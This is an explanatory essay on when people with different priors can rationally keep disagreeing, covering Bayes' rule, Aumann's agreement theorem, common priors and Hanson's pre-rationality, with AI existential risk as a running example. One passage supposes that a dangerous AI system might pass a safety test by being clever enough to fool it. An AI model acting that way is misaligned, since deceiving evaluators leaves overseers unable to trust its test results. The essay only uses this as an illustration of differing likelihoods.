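# When it is rational to stop arguing with someone whose priors differ radically

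## What is a prior, and how can two people's priors differ?

Two careful people can hear the same arguments, understand each other and still disagree because they started from very different assumptions. Several fields have studied parts of the old practical question of whether they should keep arguing. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when rational agents must end up agreeing. Philosophers have asked whether some disagreements are too deep for argument to resolve. In the last few years, forecasting researchers have brought opponents together and recorded how much their views changed. Much of this work uses the vocabulary of Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly people should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs.

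A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A prior is the credence a person has before taking into account the evidence under discussion, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Both terms are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so a person's posterior after seeing Monday's evidence is their prior when they consider new evidence on Tuesday.

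The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core rules that most Bayesians accept. First, a person's credences, or degrees of belief, must behave like probabilities, so their credences in all the rival possibilities add up to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the person lowers their credence in every possibility it rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. If one possibility was twice as probable as another and the evidence rules out neither, it stays twice as probable.

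Neither rule determines a person's prior. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a stricter rule, usually that people spread their credence evenly when they have no reason to favour one possibility. But people can do this in more than one way, so two people who both try to start with no opinion can still disagree. Suppose they know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading credence evenly over the lengths gives a probability of 1/3 that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over the areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 3/15, or 1/5. One well-known repair gives 1/2.

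### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic of updating is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

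Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* describes a medical test that comes out positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. A test with rates of 60% and 20% would provide the same evidence, because only the ratio matters. If one patient in five is sick, a positive result raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 43%.

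Two people might disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A skeptic puts the chance at 0.12% and a concerned researcher at 20%, the figures the Forecasting Research Institute reported for two such groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Their odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of about 208. Suppose they then see new evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio.

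| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Skeptic | Concerned researcher | Gap in percentage points | Ratio between their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 0.12% | 20% | about 20 | 208 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | about 85 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | about 8 | 208 |

The last column cannot change, because the likelihood ratio multiplies both people's odds and so cancels out of the ratio between them. But the gap in percentage points widens until the likelihood ratio reaches about 58, where the skeptic is at 6.5% and the concerned researcher at 93.5%, and then narrows.

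Both people in the middle row have updated correctly, although their views began as "almost certainly not" and "probably not" and now flatly contradict each other. An onlooker might well conclude that one of them was being stubborn. They have diverged, but they moved in the same direction, and *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) uses "polarization" only for people who move in opposite directions.

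Evidence against catastrophe narrows the gap between their probabilities straight away. A likelihood ratio of 1/100 takes the concerned researcher down to about 0.25% and the skeptic to 0.0012%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208, but for many decisions the difference would hardly matter any more.

A small probability can also stay small after strong evidence. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that one person in 15,000 has, and an eye feature that is ten times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. Finding the feature raises the odds of having the condition to only about 1 in 1,500. The skeptic would need a likelihood ratio of roughly 830 to reach even odds on catastrophe, while the concerned researcher would need only 4. No ratio is large enough for someone whose prior is exactly zero.

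Arguments fit this scheme less neatly than test results do. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had made no new observation. A rule of updating only on new evidence can't account for that. The standard reply is that he learned the implication itself, but philosophers still dispute whether this reply works. Many arguments resemble Einstein's derivation because they show what a person's existing evidence already implies. If the skeptic worked through an argument years ago, hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

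### Where the difference comes from

Nobody could tell from the two numbers alone why the skeptic and the concerned researcher are so far apart, and each possible reason calls for a different kind of conversation. They may have different priors in the strict sense. But one may instead have evidence the other lacks, or they may interpret shared evidence differently or use a phrase in different ways. People also sometimes mistake a clash of values for a dispute about probabilities.

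Suppose first that the skeptic and the concerned researcher have read all the same papers. The skeptic starts from how often predictions of the end of the world have failed, and the researcher starts from what has tended to happen to less capable species when a more capable one arrived. This looks like a pure difference in priors, and *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) traces such differences to cultural background and individual learning histories. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what made the priors differ, and whether it could have been different friends, careers or kindergarten teachers. If so, the two may have started with the same prior and reached different posteriors through different experiences. An economic model can stipulate the answer, as *Slow persuasion* (2019) does when it allows priors to differ without any private information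 to explain it. Real people can only ask each other where their starting points came from. If part of the difference comes from an experience, one of them can describe it and the other can update on it. Only shared evidence can reduce the rest, and the table gives an idea of how much is needed. If the rest concerns what counts as good evidence, philosophers call it a deep disagreement, and then it is not obvious that shared evidence helps either.

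Disagreements are easier to resolve when they come from private evidence. Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which two people share a prior and differ only in their information. There are three possibilities, a, b and c, and a is twice as probable as either of the others. Both people are asked how probable it is that the truth is b or c. The first can rule nothing out and answers 1/2. The second has learned that c is false and answers 1/3. The disagreement ends once the second person tells the first that c is false. A concerned researcher who has seen a laboratory's unpublished test results is in much the same position as the second person, and the remedy is to share them. Sharing evidence can be slow, however. Wei Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that two honest people may go on disagreeing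 because they would have to exchange too much information. In the comments, Dai adds that people also take different shortcuts and make different mistakes in their reasoning. Going through the steps together may catch some of those.

Two people can also assign different likelihoods to the same result. Say an AI system passes a safety test. The skeptic thinks a dangerous system would probably have failed, so the skeptic's estimate falls below 0.12%. The concerned researcher thinks a dangerous system would have been clever enough to pass anyway, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1, and stays at 20%. The factor of 208 between their odds held steady only because they agreed on the likelihoods, and here it grows. Americans seem to think this is common. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 67% attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts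 mainly to differing interpretations of the same information.

Different likelihoods can come from different priors about something else, as an example of Danenberg's shows. Two voters wonder whether the liberal or the conservative policy is best on economics, and likewise on immigration. The first gives 3/8 to liberal on both, 1/8 to conservative on both and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures. The second swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. Then both learn that the mixtures are wrong, and nothing else. The first voter's credence in the liberal economic policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4, the second's falls from 3/8 to 1/4, and their credences on immigration change in the same way. They agree exactly on how probable the news was under each of the four combinations. On economics taken alone, though, the news favours the liberal policy by 9 to 5 for one voter and the conservative policy by 9 to 5 for the other,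 because they have different priors about immigration. The useful thing to discuss is therefore how probable each person would find a result if the claim were true and if it were false, preferably before the result is in, and what background assumption leads them to those probabilities.

Sometimes people seem to disagree because they use a word differently. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means getting behind it. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* recommends banning the disputed expression and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. The skeptic might use "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction, while the concerned researcher also counts a permanent loss of control to machines.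 If they drop the phrase and each give one probability for extinction and another for permanent loss of control, part of their disagreement may disappear.

People's probabilities can also differ because of how a question is worded. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die known to have a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked whether a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. In *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, Halpern and Kets (2012) proved that ambiguity alone can keep people with the same prior in disagreement. They also showed that any such disagreement can be redescribed as a difference in priors, but not every difference in priors can be redescribed as ambiguity. An outsider could therefore conclude that two people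 have different priors when they only mean different things by the same words.

Differences in values are separate from differences in priors. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. For example, John's mother thinks football is dangerous and does not want him to play. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so more injury statistics would not resolve their disagreement. Similarly, the skeptic and the concerned researcher could both estimate the risk at 10% and still disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify it. Agreement on the facts often softens a conflict of attitudes, but Stevenson thought the conflict could remain even when people agreed on all the facts. For conflicts that remain, Lander University's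 *Introduction to Logic* recommends rhetoric and persuasion. People can also bargain, since they can settle on a policy without wanting the same things.

### Four things "stopping" can mean

One of the two may eventually want to stop arguing. That can mean four different things, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for another.

Ending the conversation is a decision about time and attention, and it changes neither person's credence. Stevenson noticed that people often differ without arguing, because they are too timid or "too economical of their time" to make an issue of it. A skeptic whose credence is 0.12% when they change the subject has stopped arguing but still disagrees with the concerned researcher.

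Suspending judgment means changing one's attitude toward a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement lists it as a third option beside believing and disbelieving the claim, and Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* that it is an attitude in its own right, more than the lack of a belief. In *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin gives the example of Fred and George, equally good spellers who disagree about how to spell "ignominious". They should probably both suspend judgment and consult a dictionary.

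It is less clear how to express suspended judgment as a credence. A credence of 0.5 may not be adequate. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose mixture is unknown. Giving 0.5 as the probability of drawing a white ball from either urn doesn't show how much less we know about the second. Some Bayesians use a range of numbers for such cases. A skeptic who suspended judgment in this sense would withdraw the 0.12% and perhaps offer "anywhere from 0 to 30%" instead.

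Moving toward another person's view means treating their credence as evidence. The skeptic can do this without hearing any new argument about AI. He or she notices that a careful person who has read the same papers has a credence of 20%, suspects a mistake somewhere, and moves up to, say, 1%.

Finally, a person can keep a view while waiting for evidence. The skeptic stays at 0.12%, agrees with the concerned researcher on an event that would be a hundred times more probable if catastrophe were coming than if it were not, and commits to moving to 10.7% if it happens. The skeptic has an opinion in the meantime and can act on it, unlike the people Matthew McGrath discusses in *Being Neutral*, who suspend judgment on whether something is true because they expect more decisive evidence tomorrow. Waiting is compatible with ending the conversation, and people often do both, but someone who merely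 walks away has not committed to changing their mind.

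## Can honest reasoners who share a prior agree to disagree?

Suppose the skeptic and the concerned researcher learned that they had started with the same prior and had reached 0.12% and 20% only through their experiences since then. If both were ideal Bayesians who trusted each other, they could not compare estimates and then agree to disagree. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which he published "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right framework is in place.

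### Aumann's theorem

Under the theorem, two people who have the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge between them. This holds even if their private information is completely different and neither knows what the other has learned.

Common knowledge requires much more than both people knowing something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think nobody else knows. Once a student says it out loud, they all know that they all know it, and they all know that too, and so on without end.

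Aumann's model starts from a list of possible states of the world. A person's information sorts the states into groups. The person always knows which group contains the true state, but can't tell the states within a group apart. Economists call this sorting an information partition. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event in question happens only in states 3 and 4. Alice and Bob have these partitions:

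| Person | Groups of states the person cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Alice | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} |
| Bob | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9} |

The true state is 1. Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so her posterior for the event is 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.

Alice and Bob can each work out the other's posterior before either speaks, and the two posteriors differ. Alice knows Bob's group is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Bob can't tell whether Alice's group is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but her posterior is 1/3 either way.

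This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their posteriors aren't common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 4. In state 4, Alice would think it might be 5. In state 5, Bob would think it might be 7, and in state 7 Alice's posterior would be 0. Bob therefore doesn't know that Alice knows that he knows that her posterior is 1/3. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach, and here the chains reach all nine states.

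The proof takes five steps:

1. Collect all the states that such chains can reach from the true one, and call the collection C. It consists of whole groups from Alice's partition, because a chain that reaches one state in a group can reach the others. For the same reason it consists of whole groups from Bob's.
2. Alice's posterior is common knowledge, so it has the same value, q₁, in every one of her groups inside C.
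3. If the event has probability q₁ within each of those groups, it has probability q₁ within C as a whole. (If a third of the pupils in every class wear glasses, so do a third of the pupils in the school.)
4. The same reasoning about Bob gives the event probability q₂ within C.
5. Alice and Bob have the same prior, so there is only one probability of the event within C. Hence q₁ = q₂.

Only the last step needs the common prior. If the reasoners had different priors, they could assign the event different probabilities within C.

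### A conversation in numbers

Alice and Bob can reach common knowledge by talking. They take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each updates on what the other's announcement implies. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that with finitely many states this exchange always ends in agreement. Their nine-state dialogue runs as follows:

| Announcement | What it publicly rules out | Remaining states |
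|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing further | 1 to 3 |

Alice and Bob learn nothing new about the state from the first two announcements, because Bob already knew that it wasn't 7, 8 or 9, and Alice already knew that it wasn't 5 or 6. But each learns something about what the other could now conclude. In state 4, Alice would have started with {4, 5, 6}. Bob's announcement of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, so she would have been certain of the event and said 1. When she says 1/3 again, Bob can rule out state 4, and he lowers his probability to 1/3.

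Bob changed his view because Alice's refusal to change hers was evidence. Someone who didn't know the partitions would think that Alice had ignored Bob and that he had given in for no reason.

Two people can agree on a probability without pooling their evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they have rolled, so they agree from the start and could repeat 1/6 forever. If both have rolled a six, telling each other their rolls would make them certain of a match. The reviewer also points out that, in the dialogue, Bob works out what Alice must have seen to say what she said rather than splitting the difference with her, and people often can't do that.

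Even ideal reasoners may take a while to agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall from their earlier paper that two people can keep repeating different probabilities for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. They then prove that almost any finite sequence of announcements could open a rational conversation. For example, two people could both say 1/4 several times and then jump together to 3/4. The only exception is a sequence in which someone announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the next announcement is different. So nobody can tell from two people's numbers alone that they are irrational, unless one of them claimed certainty.

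### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people can reach approximate agreement in few enough messages for the theorem to matter in practice. When Aaronson began the work, he expected to find that they might need something like billions. If they take turns announcing their posteriors, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the largest gap they will tolerate and δ is the chance they accept of still being further apart than that. They need at most 1,000 messages for a 90% chance of agreeing within 10 percentage points, and at most a million for a 99% chance of agreeing within 1 point.

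The formula includes neither the number of possible states nor the amount each person knows. Roughly, while the two remain more than ε apart, each message shifts the announced credence by about ε, in a direction a listener could not have predicted. A random walk with steps of that size, confined between 0 and 1, reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. The messages do not have to be exact. Alice and Bob can send only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what a third person who had heard the whole conversation would estimate. The bound then keeps its form, but Aaronson's proof allows about 3,000 times as many messages.

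The chance δ is a probability under the shared prior. Both people enter the conversation expecting to agree, but they may be wrong if the true state is one their prior made very improbable. Aaronson remarks that real adversaries don't usually enter arguments expecting to convince or be convinced.

Calculating the messages is much harder than sending them. Aaronson designed a procedure for people with limited computing power. It assumes that they can estimate the answer in any imagined state and can imagine states consistent with what either of them knows. Alice imagines states that fit her information, then states Bob might consider possible in each of those, then states she would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one layer for every message. Both add a little random noise to their announcements to hide small errors in their estimates. An observer with unlimited computing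 power could then hardly distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

The number of steps again doesn't depend on how much the two people know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 1/2, which is barely agreement, the bound exceeds 2^36864 steps of imagining or estimating, a number with more than 11,000 digits. Aaronson conceded that the procedure was impractical and expected others to improve it. The figure is only what his method might need, and another method might need far less. He concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that attention should return to where different priors come from. His bound on messages supports this well, but his bound on computation supports it only in principle, and a person who can't work out what someone else's credence implies has an honest reason for not changing their own.

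### Are persistent disagreements dishonest?

Real people disagree for decades. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that most such disagreements are dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the disputants break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others, even if nobody lies about their opinions.

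Cowen and Hanson's standard concerns self-favouring priors, which lead people to assume without evidence that they reason better than others. They cite one survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise others for favouring themselves, as when a judge hears a case in which he or she has an interest, yet most behave as if their own judgment deserved extra weight. Self-deception keeps them from noticing this. Mood and framing also arbitrarily shape anyone's first impression of a topic, and combined with self-favouring priors, they can produce endless disagreements.

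Part of the evidence is that human disagreement is predictable. If John says a car is six years old and Mary then says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. In the nine-state dialogue, a listener who knew the partitions but had heard only the announcements could make no such prediction. After Alice's first 1/3, six states remain. Bob would say 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3, the number Alice just gave. After Bob's 1/2, Alice would say 1/3 in three of the remaining states and 1 in the fourth, which averages 1/2. A single stubborn exchange proves nothing, as *Rational Dialogues* showed, but if people reliably move back toward their own last statement across thousands of conversations, they aren't behaving like Bayesians with a common prior.

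Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how many people are meta-rational, their term for those who meet the standard. If one in ten thousand of two million academics were meta-rational, and each academic had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, about ten pairs should have found each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart perhaps from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and infer that meta-rational people are extremely rare or can't recognise one another. This is weak evidence, because ten quiet pairs among two million academics would be easy to miss.

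People also notice quarrels more than agreements. The essay *Aumann-agreement is common* gives everyday examples of people taking others at their word. In one, a museum tells visitors that someone fell off an adventurer's raft, and they believe it. This counts against the idea that people generally ignore what others believe, but it doesn't explain why disputes last, because the visitors had no settled view to give up.

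Persistent disagreement shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. Cowen and Hanson's charge depends on which one.

Nobody is a perfect Bayesian, but Cowen and Hanson argue that a "rational core" is enough, just as a truth-seeking chief executive can treat biased employees' reports as data and correct for the biases before making a statement. This helps with bias, but much less with the limits on computation that Aaronson's figures illustrate. The LessWrong reviewer describes trying to interpret someone's new credence of 70% and getting only as far as "umm ... I got nothing". An honest reasoner can fail in this way because the inference is too hard. Aumann also noted that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

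Honesty in the ordinary sense is less of a problem. People sometimes argue for sport, but Cowen and Hanson accept that they mostly believe what they say. A small suspicion that the other person is insincere or has misunderstood justifies only a small gap in credence. If two people would agree without any insincerity or misunderstanding, and both put the chance that either is present at 5%, their credences can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The skeptic and the concerned researcher are about 20 points apart, so they would need to put that chance at 20% or more.

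The theorem still roughly holds when common knowledge is imperfect, which matters because nobody is ever completely sure of being understood. Cowen and Hanson cite one result that near-certainty on both sides forces near-agreement, and another that the two people needn't know each other's exact estimates, as long as they are mutually aware that one is at least as high as the other. But the philosopher Harvey Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also assumes the two people commonly know which prior they share and that each updates on it by Bayes' rule. Two strangers could share a prior without knowing it. They would then have no sure way to interpret each other's announcements, and could go on disagreeing in good faith.

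Cowen and Hanson say that the common prior is the one condition that cannot be relaxed. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree. Cowen and Hanson ask where a prior came from. If Mary thinks that nature could just as easily have given her John's prior and given John hers, she has little reason to prefer her own. This argument is strongest against a prior that amounts to "I reason better than you", because John and Mary would each have held the opposite view in the other's place.

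Cowen and Hanson's accusation of dishonesty is weaker against the skeptic and the concerned researcher, because neither starts from a high opinion of their own reasoning. The skeptic starts from failed predictions of doom, and the researcher from the fate of less capable species. Cowen and Hanson allow for honest disagreements that rest on general attitudes of this kind. Their accusation fits better if the skeptic can only justify discounting the researcher's 20% by saying that the researcher isn't thinking clearly, and the researcher says the same about the skeptic. If the two can trace the gap to different starting points instead, they can know each other's credences exactly and still disagree honestly.

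## What happens to agreement when priors differ?

Aumann's proof needs the common prior only in its last step, and changing Bob's prior in the nine-state example shows what happens without it. Alice still gives all nine states equal weight, but Bob now gives state 3 ten times as much weight as each of the others, so his prior for state 3 is 10/18, while hers is 1/9. Each knows the other's prior. As before, the event happens in states 3 and 4, the true state is 1, Alice can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, and Bob can't tell 1, 2, 3 and 4 apart.

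| Announcement | What it publicly rules out | Remaining states |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 11/13 | 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 5/6 | Nothing further | 1 to 3 |

Each announcement rules out the same states as it did when the priors were equal. By the end, Alice and Bob have the same information: the state is 1, 2 or 3. Alice weights those states equally and stays at 1/3. Bob weights them 1, 1 and 10, which gives him 10/12, or 5/6. They could repeat these numbers forever, and each could predict the other's next one. The conversation has reduced the gap between them from 51 percentage points to 50.

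New information from outside could still change their beliefs. If a third person told them that the state isn't 1, Alice's probability would rise to 1/2 and Bob's to 10/11, and their odds would still differ by a factor of ten. They would agree only if they learned whether the state is 3.

Alice could use Bob's 11/13 only because she knew his prior. If she had assumed that he weighted the states equally, she would have found that none of his groups could produce that number. She might then have decided that he had made a mistake or seen something she didn't know about. Lederman pointed out that strangers face this difficulty.

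### Must rational people have the same prior?

Most economic models assume that people have common priors, which rules out someone like Bob. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, describes the usual justification, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It holds that people with no information would all assign the same probabilities, so any difference in their credences must come from what they have learned since. Aumann wrote in 1987 that a list of the papers relying on common priors would be longer than his own text. He later defended the assumption by arguing that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. On that view, Bob's extra weight on state 3 is either a mistake or the result of evidence he has forgotten.

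Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage developed, derives both separately for each person. Morris also pressed the point Aumann had conceded, that real people's disagreements count against common priors. A defender of common priors can reply that a probability can be more or less accurate, while a taste can't. That is a good reason to let evidence change probabilities, but it doesn't establish which prior to start from.

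Faruk Gul's objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) concerns the moment when people supposedly had their priors. If an economist uses the model only to describe what people now believe about the world and each other, that earlier moment is a fiction, and assuming that people agreed then is meaningless. If the economist treats the moment as real, Gul thinks the theory is no longer Bayesian. Hellman records a simpler worry, that people have had different experiences and interpreted them differently since birth, so they never all had the same information.

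Hellman credits Morris and others with proving that two people lack a common prior exactly when some bet looks profitable to both, whatever private information each of them has. Suppose that Alice pays Bob £1 if the state is 3, and he pays her £1 if it isn't. After their conversation, she expects to gain 33p and he expects to gain 67p. Each still wants the bet after learning that the other wants it too. If they had a common prior, the other's willingness to bet would be a reason to reconsider. The skeptic and the concerned researcher would both welcome a bet on catastrophe at odds that implied a 5% chance, although a catastrophe might make it hard for the researcher to collect.

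Dov Samet devised another test, which Hellman also describes. Someone asks Alice for her credence, then asks Bob what he expects her answer to be, then asks Alice what she expects Bob's answer to that to be, and so on. Without the conversation, and with equal weights, the answers approach 2/9 whoever goes first. With Bob's unequal weights, they approach 5/18 if the questions begin with Alice's credence and 11/18 if they begin with his. But reaching those limits would take infinitely many questions. Economists have proved that, as long as the original priors rule out the same states, any finite set of such answers also fits some model with a common prior, so no real interview could prove that two people lack one.

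In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet proved that, unless the information partitions have one special form, the beliefs that fit a common prior are a topologically negligible part of all possible beliefs. The nine-state partitions don't have that form. Even if Bob gave state 3 a weight of 1.01 instead of 10, he and Alice would still have no common prior. The result is weaker evidence about real people, whose beliefs aren't a random selection from all possible beliefs, but it does suggest that a shared prior needs an explanation, such as a shared origin.

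### Pre-priors

The most developed argument for common priors since Aumann's is about where priors come from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) formalized the question he and Cowen had asked about Mary, who could just as easily have received John's prior.

In a standard model everyone knows everyone else's prior for certain, so nobody can wonder how people came to have them. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, before anyone had a prior. A pre-prior is the set of credences a person would have had at that stage, both about the world and about which priors people would receive. Hanson then requires a person's prior to match what they would get by starting from their pre-prior and learning everyone's actual priors. He calls this condition pre-rationality:

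q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here q is person i's pre-prior, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that people received, and E is any event. Different people can have different pre-priors.

Suppose a coin toss decided whether Bob or Alice would give extra weight to state 3, and Bob got the extra weight. The pre-rationality condition must hold however the coin landed, so Bob's pre-prior must give state 3 a probability of 5/9 if he got the extra weight, and 1/9 if Alice got it and he got equal weights. Those probabilities can differ only if he thinks the coin toss was connected with the true state. If he thinks it was an ordinary coin toss, he can't be pre-rational and still have a different prior from Alice's.

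To keep his prior, Bob must believe he would have received it only in circumstances that made state 3 more likely. By the formula, he must also think that once he knows his own prior, Alice's gives him no further information about the truth. If Alice is pre-rational, she must think the same about her prior and his. Each must therefore claim a special origin for their own prior, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title. People who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

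Hanson thinks the ordinary explanations of where people's priors come from don't justify disagreements based on those priors. In one of his examples, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and both attribute the disagreement to their priors. Neither can defend their prior as an inherited tendency, because siblings inherit genes at random, and which genes they get has nothing to do with the size of the universe. Upbringing doesn't help much either. A child might be unusually good at choosing which adults to copy, but Hanson would count that as extra information rather than a different prior. He also borrows an extreme case: if you learned that you firmly believed fleas sing because an experimenter had altered your brain, it would be irrational to go on believing it.

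The skeptic and the concerned researcher could both accept that each would have started with the other's prior if they had swapped university departments. If they also think that their choice of department had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, neither can keep their prior and be pre-rational. The skeptic might reply that the record of failed predictions of doom is evidence and not just an attitude picked up from colleagues. The skeptic can then show that record to the researcher, and they are no longer arguing about priors.

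One objection to Hanson comes from the essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, which is sympathetic to his intuitions but points out that nobody has a pre-prior. Hanson had to invent pre-priors to state his condition, and it isn't obvious why the condition should matter to people who don't have them.

The essay also discusses an example of Wei Dai's, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot breaks no law of probability, but it fails Hanson's condition, which includes no method for correcting the problem. Hanson suggests that people who learn that a gene made them optimistic should move toward the average for their species. In the discussion of the essay, a critic replies that there is no reason to think the average is better than one's current prior. Hanson answers the wider complaint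 by saying that a method for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask. That seems fair for a first proposal, but Bob still knows that something is wrong without knowing what to believe instead.

A deeper objection is that justification has to stop somewhere. According to the essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that people needn't give up a prior just because a biased process produced it, since no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps. Values raise another difficulty. If two siblings differ only because they happened to inherit different genes, averaging their beliefs may seem sensible, but hardly anyone thinks they should average their tastes. Hanson doesn't think his argument extends to values, whereas Dai thinks it does, so Morris's question about utilities and probabilities comes up again.

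The origin of a prior still matters despite these objections. People often end an argument by saying "we just have different priors." If they ask how they got those priors, they may find that the difference comes from an accident neither of them wants to rely on.

### How far apart, and for how long

Hellman showed that two people's priors set an exact limit on how far apart their estimates can be once those estimates are common knowledge. For Alice and Bob, the gap on the original event is 5/6 minus 1/3, or 1/2. On some other questions it is zero. For example, both think states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so a bet that pays £1 in state 1 and loses £1 in state 2 would be worth nothing to either of them.

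Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* extends this to any number of people with a measure called prior distance, which is zero when a common prior exists. The distance limits the bets that people can knowingly make with each other. If it is 0.02 and the most anyone can win or lose is £100, it can't be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain at least £2. People whose priors are nearly the same can therefore agree to disagree only slightly.

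Hellman also proved that more information can only reduce the prior distance, and that a limited number of refinements to what people know will produce a common prior. But people can still disagree when the prior distance is zero, because it covers the whole model and not just the true state. At the end of Alice and Bob's conversation, the distance is zero because one prior fits both people's beliefs in every state. That prior could, for instance, put all its weight on state 4, where both would be certain of the event. However, it has to give states 1, 2 and 3 no probability, and the true state is 1, where Alice and Bob still disagree by 50 percentage points.

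Sharing more evidence often brings people closer to agreement than further discussion does. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people see the same growing body of data and agree about which events have probability zero, they will almost certainly end up making nearly the same predictions about all future data, however different their priors were.

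Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The skeptic starts with a credence of 0.12% that it is the 60% coin, and the concerned researcher starts with 20%. Every head multiplies their odds by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the skeptic is at 80% and the researcher at 99.9%. After 200 tosses with 120 heads, both are above 99.9%. The theorem puts no limit on how many tosses agreement can take, though, and people with more extreme priors would need more.

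Both people in this example know how to interpret a coin landing heads. But when people are unsure how to interpret their data, even unlimited evidence may not bring them to agree, as Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*.

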